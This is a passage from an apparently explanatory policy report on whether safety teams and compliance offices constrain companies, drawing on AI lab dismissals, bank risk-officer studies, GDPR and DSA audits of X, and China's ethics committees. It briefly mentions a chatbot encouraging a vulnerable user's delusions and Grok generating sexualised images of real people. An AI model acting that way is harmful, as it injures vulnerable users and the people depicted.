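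### Dismissals and speaking up

A right to object is of little use to employees who expect to lose their jobs for using it. The best-known case is Timnit Gebru's disputed departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google said it was accepting her resignation. She says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

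This dispute was about a publication, and no product launch depended on it. But the paper criticised a type of model that Google was already using in its search engine, and the team's job was to assess such risks. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

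OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had removed sensitive material from a document about safety and sent it to outside researchers for comment. He had also shared a memo about the company's weak security with board members. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

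OpenAI also cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 for an alleged "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

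Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared.

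Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter. A developer has legitimate secrets, including attack methods its own models have discovered, and it cannot let every employee decide which to share. The three researchers may have broken a rule, but a company could also enforce such a rule more strictly against critics than against everyone else.

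Companies that dismiss safety staff often cite their handling of information, as Google did with Mitchell and OpenAI did with Aschenbrenner and the three researchers. Safety staff are especially vulnerable to this charge. They have far more occasions to break rules about sharing information than engineers who only build products, because much of their work involves telling people things, such as warning a board member, briefing an outside evaluator or comparing methods with another company.

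A dismissal, fair or not, can make colleagues afraid to speak if they are unsure which conversations are allowed. The three researchers said this had happened to their former colleagues. That is only their impression, and they had left by then, but it would be a natural reaction. Whistleblower law may not help someone dismissed for a routine conversation with an evaluator. A written list of what staff may share with each outside organisation would protect them better and make a real breach easier to prove.

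Engineers use redundancy, meaning a second safeguard that still works when the first one fails. David Robinson writes about the absence of redundancy in an essay in The Atlantic. A safety team can provide redundancy only if it can disagree with the executives whose decisions it checks.

Suppose executives would wrongly launch 10 out of every 100 models that have a serious fault. If a safety team independently catches 90% of those mistakes and can always stop the launch, only one faulty model gets through on average. Now suppose the staff are afraid and say nothing in half of the cases when executives want to launch. With the same tests and formal powers, the team then stops an average of 4.5 launches instead of nine, and 5.5 faulty models get through.

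Outside evaluators can provide some of the missing backup, because a developer's executives cannot dismiss them. In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors work inside the company. But evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so their work also suffers if employees are afraid to talk.

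## What do compulsory risk and compliance offices in other fields show?

Banks, large employers and companies that handle personal data have had specialist offices for much longer than AI developers have. Their experience suggests that an office can help when it has expertise, senior backing and access to the board, but that a law requiring one may change very little. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the United States required large banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers. Researchers found no sign that the requirement reduced risk at the banks that had to add them.

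The best evidence comes from banking, where outcomes are relatively easy to measure. Listed banks have daily share prices and file standard figures on bad loans, so researchers don't have to ask executives how well their risk programmes work.

### Risk officers' rank and bank losses

A chief risk officer oversees risk across a bank. Part of the job is to restrain traders and executives, who can earn large bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally lose enormous sums. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested whether banks with stronger risk management lost less. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They built a Risk Management Index from six measures, mostly from the banks' public filings.

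| Part of the index | Average, 1995–2010 |
|---|---|
| Bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% of cases |
| The officer is an executive officer of the bank | 40.2% of cases |
| The officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% of cases |
| The officer's pay, excluding shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% of cases |
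| The risk committee met more often than the average bank's | 43.9% of cases |

(Each case is one bank in one year.)

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six measures using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to choose the weights themselves, but the weights do not show which measure reduces risk most. Some of the pay figures are estimates, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. When the risk officer was not one of them, the researchers assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth.

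By 2008, every bank in the sample had a risk officer, so differences in the index came entirely from the officer's rank and pay and from the board's risk committee.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. An index one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) went with 11% lower tail risk. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on its worst days, so a reduction of that size would be a modest benefit, bringing the fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%.

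A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their controls after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The link with lower tail risk remained in both tests. But a bank's attitude to risk can change, and the researchers acknowledge that such a change is very difficult to separate from the effect of the risk function.

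They also tested the officer's relative pay separately from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with a well-paid officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone was significantly linked to tail risk. The study therefore supports giving risk management more weight inside a company, but does not justify a rule about the officer's salary.

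Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied a main sample of 372 US banks, whose shares lost an average of 38% between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had significantly better share returns than other banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had significantly worse returns. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive who wants growth has a conflict of interest with an officer who wants to limit risk. Having a risk committee, or having a risk officer on the executive board, was not associated with better returns.

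This is one of the few direct tests of a reporting line, but the researchers knew who the officer reported to at only 85 banks. Seven had an officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a few unusual banks could have produced the whole result. The researchers measured the banks' structures in 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them, but better-run banks may have been more likely to choose a direct line to the board.

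### When a risk officer encourages more risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) followed 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that appointing a chief risk officer could have the opposite of the intended effect. Banks that appointed one later used more of the new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

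One explanation is that risk officers wanted executives to value them. An officer who only says no is unpopular in a bank that rewards profit, so the officers "rebranded themselves", as Pernell told the American Sociological Association. They offered to maximise profit for a given level of risk. From that point of view, an unused safety margin was a waste, and derivatives were a way for the bank to take as much risk as its limits allowed.

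The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. According to the University of Toronto's account of the research, other managers took the creation of a senior post as a sign that somebody was already dealing with risk, so they had less reason to police themselves. Some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed assumed the same about specialist teams in technology companies.

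Banks that planned to trade more derivatives may have appointed a risk officer because of those plans. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses tended to score higher on their index. More derivatives do not necessarily mean larger losses, since banks also use them to protect themselves. The two studies are compatible because Pernell and colleagues looked at what happened when a bank created the post, while much of the index measures how much weight the bank gave the post.

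### When the law required the office

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of board members. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Because the law forced some banks to create offices they had chosen not to have, it is close to the experiment that would settle the question for AI.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to add a committee or an officer with banks that already had them when the law passed. If daily swings in share price had fallen from 3% to 2% in both groups, for example, the new offices would have had no visible effect, because banks that had changed nothing improved just as much. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

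CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises the final results, which use data up to 2018 and several measures of risk. Across 120 versions of the analysis, risk was significantly lower in 3%, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction. The 120 versions also reuse much of the same data, so the 14% is not good evidence that the offices made banks riskier.

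The 2019 version of the study found that banks as a whole did become less risky after the law, so other parts of Dodd-Frank may have worked. Banks also wrote more about risk, using the word an average of 170 times in their annual reports for 2005 and 322 times in those for 2015. But this increase was unrelated to the requirement for committees and officers, according to a summary by Drexel LeBow, the business school where Daniel works.

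The rules required the committee to have an independent chair, meet at least once a quarter and include an expert in risk management. The officer had to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. These are sensible protections for independence, and many proposals for AI include similar ones. But the researchers could not tell from public filings whether officers had that access or whether the experts were good enough. The results may therefore mean either that the protections don't work or that banks adopted them only on paper.

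Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, suggest another explanation: many of the affected banks didn't need a committee. A bank that mainly lends to households and small firms can follow its risks through ordinary accounts, which its audit committee already checks, but a bank that trades derivatives needs forward-looking estimates that accountants don't produce. Before the law, the banks that set up risk committees tended to be large and complex.

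Banks that were legally required to set up a risk committee were no less risky afterwards. Banks that had voluntarily set one up before 2010 had smaller losses on their worst days, although their share prices were more volatile overall. The clearest benefits came from expertise. On the voluntary committees, raising the share of members with risk expertise from zero to half was associated with bad loans that were lower by 0.25% of assets, which is half the 2006 average of 0.5% for banks with a committee.

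Stulz and colleagues also found that large banks with a risk committee in 2006 did no better in the crisis than those without one, even when the committee had more expertise. This is hard to reconcile with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that experienced, active committees were linked to benefits. The studies define risk committees and expertise differently, and both rely on a few dozen banks for the crisis years. Together, they provide weaker evidence that a strong risk function protected banks in 2008 than Ellul and Yerramilli's study does alone.

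A compulsory office can also lose time to the rules that created it. Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 people who chaired risk committees at financial companies, 14 of them at banks. The chairs said that regulatory matters took up an average of 54% of meeting time. They spoke directly to the risk officer and described active oversight, and none of those whose committee existed because of the law wanted to give the work back to the audit committee. But they said they seldom disagreed with management about risk policy, with an average rating of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Managers may have brought them sound policies, or the chairs may not have challenged managers much.

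Rules about what a board does may work better than rules about which offices it has. *Risk governance* examined US banks that adopted "risk appetite" practices after regulators intervened. A risk appetite is the amount of risk a board has decided to accept, and it gives a risk officer a standard to measure managers against. The practices were associated with better performance and strongly linked to tail risk, but this does not establish that they caused the improvement.

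### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank was large enough to be legally required to have a chief risk officer, but it had none for about eight months of 2022. It failed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money when they learned of the losses.

The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, suggests that the vacancy was not the main cause. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it had a risk officer. In April 2022 it responded to one breach by changing the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns and took no account of risk. A new risk officer that spring would have faced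 executives with good financial reasons to ignore warnings.

The vacancy is more useful as a sign of how little the bank's leaders valued the role. Supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses but, by the Federal Reserve's own account, did not act forcefully enough to get them fixed. A legal duty to fill a post does little if the regulator tolerates a long vacancy. Even if the post had been filled, whoever held it would have needed enough authority to reject the new assumptions.

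### Assigning responsibility in employment

Offices have a better record in employment. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, examined which diversity measures were followed by more women and black people in management at 708 private workplaces in the United States between 1971 and 2002. Dobbin later co-wrote the critical study of bank risk officers. The researchers surveyed employers about which measures they had adopted and when, and combined the answers with the consistent workforce data that larger employers had to report to the federal government every year.

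The study compared measures that gave someone responsibility for progress with measures meant to change managers' attitudes. The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after a workplace adopted each measure.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
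| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

Committees and staff have real but modest effects. If black women held 2% of management jobs, for example, a 27% increase in the odds would raise their share to about 2.5%. Training worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for results. One plausible reason is that a committee or manager can check whether trainees have changed anything after the course ends, which otherwise nobody would do.

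Diversity committees did at least as well as full-time staff for women, whereas part-time review boards in technology companies have often struggled. The committees typically brought together people from different departments, including some with influence over hiring and promotion. These members could change decisions in their own departments, on which a specialist without such influence could only advise. For AI, this suggests that a committee of product managers with reliable information about the products might achieve something that a committee of outside advisers could not.

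The researchers compared workplaces before and after they adopted each measure, which gives stronger evidence than comparing employers at a single point in time. But employers chose when to adopt the measures, so a new chief executive who cared about diversity could have both set up a committee and promoted more women. Employers also had to remember adoption dates from years earlier.

Most of these offices were voluntary. The study's closest evidence on a legal requirement comes from federal contractors, which at the time had to write equal opportunity plans and put a manager in charge of them. Some diversity measures worked better at these employers. But contractors also faced government reviews and could lose their contracts, so their better results may be due as much to outside pressure as to the manager.

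### Symbolic compliance

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the main theory of why such offices can fail. She started with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination without defining it precisely or specifying what employers had to do to prevent it. To show that they were complying, employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these structures as the sensible response, and other employers copied them.

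In Edelman's account, the structures gradually came to stand for compliance, so an employer with an office and a policy looked fair whether or not its decisions had changed. She calls a structure symbolic when it signals attention to the law, and such a structure can also be effective. The danger is that the signal will satisfy everyone who might otherwise ask about results.

Courts make this danger worse when they accept an employer's compliance structures as evidence of fair treatment. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished judges who only mentioned these structures, judges who treated them as relevant, and judges who deferred to them, inferring fair treatment from them without asking whether they worked. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when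 the person suing had little power and when the judge had to rule on something that could not be observed directly, such as a manager's motives.

This is understandable, because judges can easily check whether a complaint procedure exists but have much less information about whether employees trust it. Two Supreme Court decisions in 1998 gave such procedures a formal role in cases where a supervisor harassed an employee but took no action such as dismissing or demoting them. The employer could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. An employee who stayed silent for fear of retaliation could therefore lose the case, even though the procedure had not protected them.

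Deference also gives employers little legal reason to pay for a better procedure once a standard one protects them in court, and lawyers advise other clients to adopt the same version. The companies that a law was meant to govern therefore help define what it requires, a process Edelman called legal endogeneity.

The sample of court opinions leaves out disputes that were settled or never reached a court, so it cannot show how often offices fail. The theory also doesn't imply that they always fail, and Kalev and colleagues found measurable change after organizations adopted similar structures. Together, the two bodies of work suggest that an office is more likely to be useful, and less likely to become symbolic, when outsiders can see its results instead of judging it only on whether it exists.

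### Data protection officers in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Article 37 covers public authorities and any organisation whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records. The requirement applies regardless of how many people the organisation employs. The officer must be an expert in data protection, but can be an employee or an outside contractor.

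Article 38 protects the officer's position. The organisation must involve the officer early in all matters of data protection, provide the resources the job needs and give the officer access to personal data and to the ways it is used. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they do not create a conflict of interest. (The EU's Digital Services Act contains similar protections for the compliance function at the largest platforms.)

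Article 39 requires the officer to advise the organisation and its staff, monitor whether they follow the law, advise on assessments of high-risk projects and work with the regulator. It does not give the officer power to stop a project. The organisation can ignore the officer's advice and remains responsible for the result. European guidance recommends that it record its reasons for not following the advice.

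The rule on conflicts of interest can be difficult to apply. In 2020, the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed its compliance, risk management and audit departments. The regulator reasoned that someone who decides how those departments use personal data cannot independently check those decisions. This complicates Schuett's proposal to expand existing risk teams, which may then have to review their own work.

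In January 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported on how the system was working. Regulators in 25 countries and institutions had jointly investigated it and received more than 17,000 replies. The Board considered the results encouraging overall. Most officers said that they had the necessary skills and clearly defined tasks, and that they were not told how to do their work.

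However, the Board also found organisations that had not appointed a legally required officer, and officers who lacked time, staff or training. Some officers had other duties that could create a conflict of interest, and some did not report to the highest level of management. The Board found these problems more than five years after the GDPR took effect, even though the regulation explicitly addresses each of them. Detailed wording may be necessary, but regulators still had to check whether organisations followed it.

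Many of the replies came from the officers or their employers, who had reason to describe their arrangements favourably. The investigation also did not establish whether organisations with better-resourced officers misused less data. Counting reported data breaches would not settle this, because better officers may detect more of them.

### Two accounts of privacy offices

Researchers who have interviewed company insiders disagree about how much privacy offices achieve. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave the more favourable account in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based largely on interviews with leading privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. They found the most ambitious practices in the United States and Germany. German law had first required many companies to appoint a data protection officer in the 1970s. In both countries, the leading officers were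 senior, took part in strategic decisions and had colleagues inside business units who raised privacy questions during design.

Bamberger and Mulligan argue that vague law helped these officers. The US Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair" and "deceptive" practices without defining them all beforehand, so companies needed an expert who could anticipate what the regulator and the public would object to. Laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches added the threat of bad publicity. Where the law consisted mainly of detailed formalities, such as registering databases with the government, privacy officers tended to spend more time on paperwork.

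Ari Waldman disagrees. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers as well as privacy staff and found that the privacy officers' ambitions often did not reach the people building products. Many engineers equated privacy with security or with giving users a notice to read, and they made design choices without consulting a privacy specialist. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he describes much of companies' privacy work as a performance in which staff complete assessments, write policies and attend training while the company continues to collect as much data as its business model demands. He thinks that many of these employees sincerely want to protect privacy, but that their employers limit what they can question.

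The researchers disagree partly because they interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, so they described what an office could achieve at its best. Senior officers may also know company policy better than they know what happens in design meetings. The engineers Waldman interviewed knew more about daily practice, but they might not have noticed when a privacy officer stopped a project before it reached them. Neither study measured harm to users.

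The more important disagreement is about vague law. Edelman and Waldman think vague law lets companies define compliance to suit themselves. Bamberger and Mulligan think it can give experts influence, because executives need somebody to interpret the risk. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the regulator. A vague duty gives an officer influence if executives expect the regulator to examine their decisions, but leaves the officer with few arguments if they expect the regulator to accept a policy and an organisation chart.

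### Features of the offices that worked

Offices with better results usually had influence over the people who made decisions. The banks that did best in the study by Aebi and colleagues had risk officers who reported to the board, and the most effective privacy officers worked with business units during design. The Dodd-Frank results suggest that legislation does not guarantee this influence, because a law can require an officer to report to the board but cannot easily make the directors listen.

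Expertise helped when it matched the risk. Among banks that chose to have these committees, the committees with more risk specialists had better results. But Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from banking and insurance, if anything, tended to do worse in the crisis. People from an industry may share the assumptions that got it into trouble. An AI company could make the same mistake if it filled its safety committee with successful product executives.

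Outside scrutiny also made an office harder to ignore. US employers had to report their workforce figures every year, so government agencies could ask why nothing had changed. The privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's account could point to a regulator that might take their company to court. Without such reports or such a regulator, managers can treat the office's activity as proof of success.

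### Differences between these fields and AI

The closest match for responsible-AI teams that work on bias is in employment. If a company uses AI to choose whom to interview, outsiders can compare how often it selects applicants from different groups, much as Kalev and colleagues compared managers. Outsiders would still need data on who applied and how qualified they were. Other harms, such as a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's delusions, have no equivalent of the annual workforce report.

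Frontier safety teams have more in common with bank risk officers, because both try to prevent rare and very large losses. When a bank takes too much risk, its shareholders lose money, even if governments and depositors also suffer, whereas much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people with no connection to its developer. A safety office might therefore protect the company very well from losses and still accept too much risk for everyone else. Measures such as share returns would not show whether it had done so.

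Researchers will also have fewer companies to study. Even in banking, Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not test the effect of risk officers by comparing banks just above the $50 billion threshold with those just below it, because too few banks were close to the threshold. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a law that covered all of them at once would leave no similar companies to compare them with. Researchers could still study a requirement that applied to the much larger number of companies that use AI.

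The benefits of a strong risk function may be invisible for years. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a higher index had better share returns during the crisis, but not in other years. An investor who studied only the calm years before 2007 would have had little reason to value a powerful risk officer. AI developers are in a similar position as long as the disasters their safety teams are meant to prevent have not happened. They also have no equivalent of the century of banking crises from which to estimate the odds.

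## Which laws already require technology companies to have such an office or committee?

The European Union requires the largest online platforms to have an independent compliance function. China requires organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered individual companies that broke earlier commitments, including Facebook and Twitter, to have privacy offices. These rules have created offices, but there is much less evidence that the offices change what companies do. The clearest example of such a change comes from Twitter, where the new owner told staff to give outsiders access to users' data, and security staff limited that access because they were worried about an FTC order.

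### The EU's rule for the largest platforms

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 25 of them had to undergo yearly audits in 2025. The Act covers AI that is part of such a service, such as the system that chooses which posts a user sees. Companies that only develop AI models have separate duties under the EU's AI Act.

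The compliance function must be independent of the company's operations and have "sufficient authority, stature and resources", according to Prighter's *Article 41 Compliance function*. Its head must be an independent senior manager who has distinct responsibility for compliance and reports directly to the company's management body. The company cannot remove the head without that body's approval.

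These conditions protect the head from product managers, but not from the management body. The EU's data protection law goes further by forbidding employers to dismiss data protection officers for doing their job. Article 41 also sets no minimum number of staff and gives the compliance officers no veto. They are responsible for ensuring that the platform identifies its risks and takes "effective" measures against them, but if managers refuse, the only power the article gives the head is to warn the management body.

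Article 41 also requires the management body to approve and review the company's risk strategies at least once a year, take an active part in decisions about risk, and ensure that the work has adequate resources. This addresses a weakness of the American banking rules, which could not make directors listen to a risk officer. Directors who ignore risk are breaking the law under Article 41, but to prove it, a regulator or auditor needs to know what happened in their meetings.

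Each platform must pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

### What the auditors found at X

FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, for the year to 23 August 2024. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* gives a separate opinion on each paragraph of Article 41.

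| Paragraph | Requirement | Opinion | What the auditors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.1 | An independent function with authority, resources and access to management | Positive | Not clear that it had enough authority; numerous delays after its requests to the business |
| 41.2 | Qualified officers, and an independent head who reports to the management body | Positive with comments | Little visibility of the function early in the period; the current head started in March 2024 and reports to the chief executive |
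| 41.3 | Officers perform a list of tasks, such as monitoring compliance | Positive | The company had assigned the tasks |
| 41.4 | Regulators have the head's contact details | Positive | The company had supplied them |
| 41.5 | Management protects the function's independence | Positive | The function was "suitably empowered" and free from foreseeable conflicts of interest |
| 41.6 | Management approves risk policies at least once a year | Positive | The company sent documents to the Commission late |
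| 41.7 | Management gives risk enough time and resources and takes part in decisions | Positive with comments | No evidence about resources; not fully satisfied that management was actively involved |

X passed every paragraph, but the auditors' comments are less reassuring than their opinions. They doubted the function's authority under 41.1, then called it suitably empowered under 41.5. They suggested that the delays might have happened because the business was still adapting to new rules, which is plausible, since the function was new and its head had been there for only about five months of the audited year. But the business could also have replied slowly because managers did not take the function seriously, and the report's summary says the function needs more influence over decisions.

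The auditors' opinion on 41.7 depended on how they treated missing evidence. X had redacted documents that might have shown how its management made decisions about risk, and it provided nothing about resources. The auditors wrote that they had seen no evidence of a breach, so they did not find one. They recommended that X keep full minutes of its risk meetings. Under this approach, a company can avoid a negative opinion by recording or disclosing very little.

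The positive opinion on 41.3 is also weak evidence of results. One of the tasks in that paragraph is to ensure that the platform takes effective measures against its risks. In the same report, the auditors found X's measures ineffective at reducing systemic risks, and its risk assessments late and insufficiently rigorous. They passed the compliance function anyway because they checked whether X had assigned the tasks, not whether the officers had succeeded at them. This resembles the deference that Edelman found among American judges.

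The auditors' overall opinion of X was negative because of failures unrelated to Article 41. Under the EU's rules, a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, and X failed several.

### Other platforms and later audits

Audit results have improved. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells compliance services, compared the reports on 23 services published in 2025 with those from the year before. The share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

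Companies probably fixed some problems after their first audit, but the second year also included four services audited for the first time. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors gave no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of the same subjects. KPMG also had to combine reports that used different methods. Where auditors gave a single opinion on a whole article, as they did for Wikipedia, KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article, so one failing could count several times.

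Article 41 is among the easier parts of the law to pass. In 2025, between 88% and 96% of services received a positive opinion on each of its seven paragraphs. Paragraph 41.7, which covers management's time, involvement and resources, had the lowest share, and it is probably the most important paragraph and the hardest to document. All the negative opinions concerned one platform, which KPMG does not name, that lacked a clear compliance structure.

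In the first year, auditors criticized Article 41(2) compliance the most, the Digital Services Act provision on the head of compliance. Of 19 services, about one received a negative opinion and about three received opinions with comments. The problems included companies with no formally established management body and a lack of active involvement in the audit. By the second year, KPMG found that compliance officers were performing their main tasks. The remaining gaps were mostly in the records, such as missing approvals from the head of compliance and weak evidence of the function's authority. Auditors often had to check a company's compliance directly because it had no governance controls they could rely on.

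Other platforms' overall results show that an audit opinion is a poor measure of harm. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative opinions in 2024, and it had the highest share of them in 2025. It probably did not become so much more dangerous in one year. Auditors may have applied a stricter standard or demanded more formal procedures. Zalando, an online fashion shop, often had controls in place, but its auditors never found them sufficient to support an opinion. The only service with a fully positive result was Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site. The Commission had opened an investigation in May 2025 into whether Stripchat and three other pornography sites did enough to protect children.

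An auditor and the regulator can also disagree about whether a company has met an obligation. FTI concluded in 2024 that X complied with the duty to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, although it thought users might find the archive impractical. The Commission disagreed, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because of barriers that made the archive hard to use. In its audit of X that year, KPMG gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation.

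An audit opinion on Article 41 therefore mainly shows that a company has an office, has given it the right tasks and can produce documents about it. It does not measure how often managers accept the office's advice or whether users are safer. Regulators have not supplied this information either. By the time of KPMG's study, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, but the main subjects were risk assessment, recommendations, advertising and the protection of children, not the compliance function.

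Investigations of those subjects could still reveal whether a compliance function works. In January 2026, the Commission began examining whether X had assessed the risks of Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company, before adding its functions to the platform. Users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people. X's compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies such risks, so the case could show whether the company consulted them about Grok before the launch and what it did with their advice.

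### China's ethics committees

China's rules cover research and development, so they can apply long before a product has users. The basic rules took effect in December 2023 and apply to science in general, including medicine and animal experiments. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has an English translation titled *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023).

Article 4 requires any organisation that works in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI to have an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. The measures do not define "sensitive", so companies have considerable room to decide that the duty does not apply to them.

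A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science and in ethics or law, people of different genders, and people from outside the organisation. Members must withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. The organisation must provide staff, office space and funding, and take effective steps to ensure the committee works independently. The measures do not specify whom the committee reports to, and they do not protect its members from dismissal.

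The committee has much stronger formal powers than a compliance officer under Article 41 of the EU's Act. Researchers must apply to the committee before starting a project covered by the measures, and the committee can reject the project, demand changes, or later suspend or end it. At least five members must attend a review meeting, and any decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. If five attend, approval needs four votes, so two members can block it.

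Some projects also need a second review by outside experts appointed by the authorities. These include systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where people's safety is at risk. The experts cannot be members of the committee that approved the project, which gives some protection if that committee is too close to management.

The Chinese government has since written separate measures for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies published a draft in August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). They issued the final text on 20 March 2026, according to the Chinese version reprinted in a staff newsletter by the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026). The ministry announced it on 3 April, according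 to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

| Question | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must set up a committee? | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that do AI work, in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures |
| What must it have? | Staff, office space, funding and independence | The same |
| What does it review? | Fairness, control, transparency, accountability, staff competence and social value | The same subjects, with human well-being listed first and privacy added |
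| Which risks must researchers assess? | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from the expected application |
| When can an outside centre do the review? | When there is no committee or it is not capable enough | The same, but a centre cannot carry out both reviews of one project |
| Which laws set the penalties? | The law on scientific progress and other laws | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

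The first change affects which companies need a committee. Under the draft, the duty depended on an organisation's capacity, so a small company with dangerous research might have escaped it. The final text appears to make the duty depend on the sensitivity of the research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial English translation, reads the final text more broadly, as requiring every company developing AI to have a committee. The wording does not settle which reading is right, but the reference to Article 4 would be odd if the duty applied to everyone, and the final text also explains what an organisation without a committee should do.

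Such an organisation can use an outside "service centre", which local authorities or government departments may set up at an existing institution. The centre must have full-time staff able to review AI projects. This is a sensible option for a small company that could not find seven suitable people, but the company then doesn't have to build any expertise of its own. The same centre cannot do both reviews, which is an improvement on the draft, which would have allowed a centre to check its own work.

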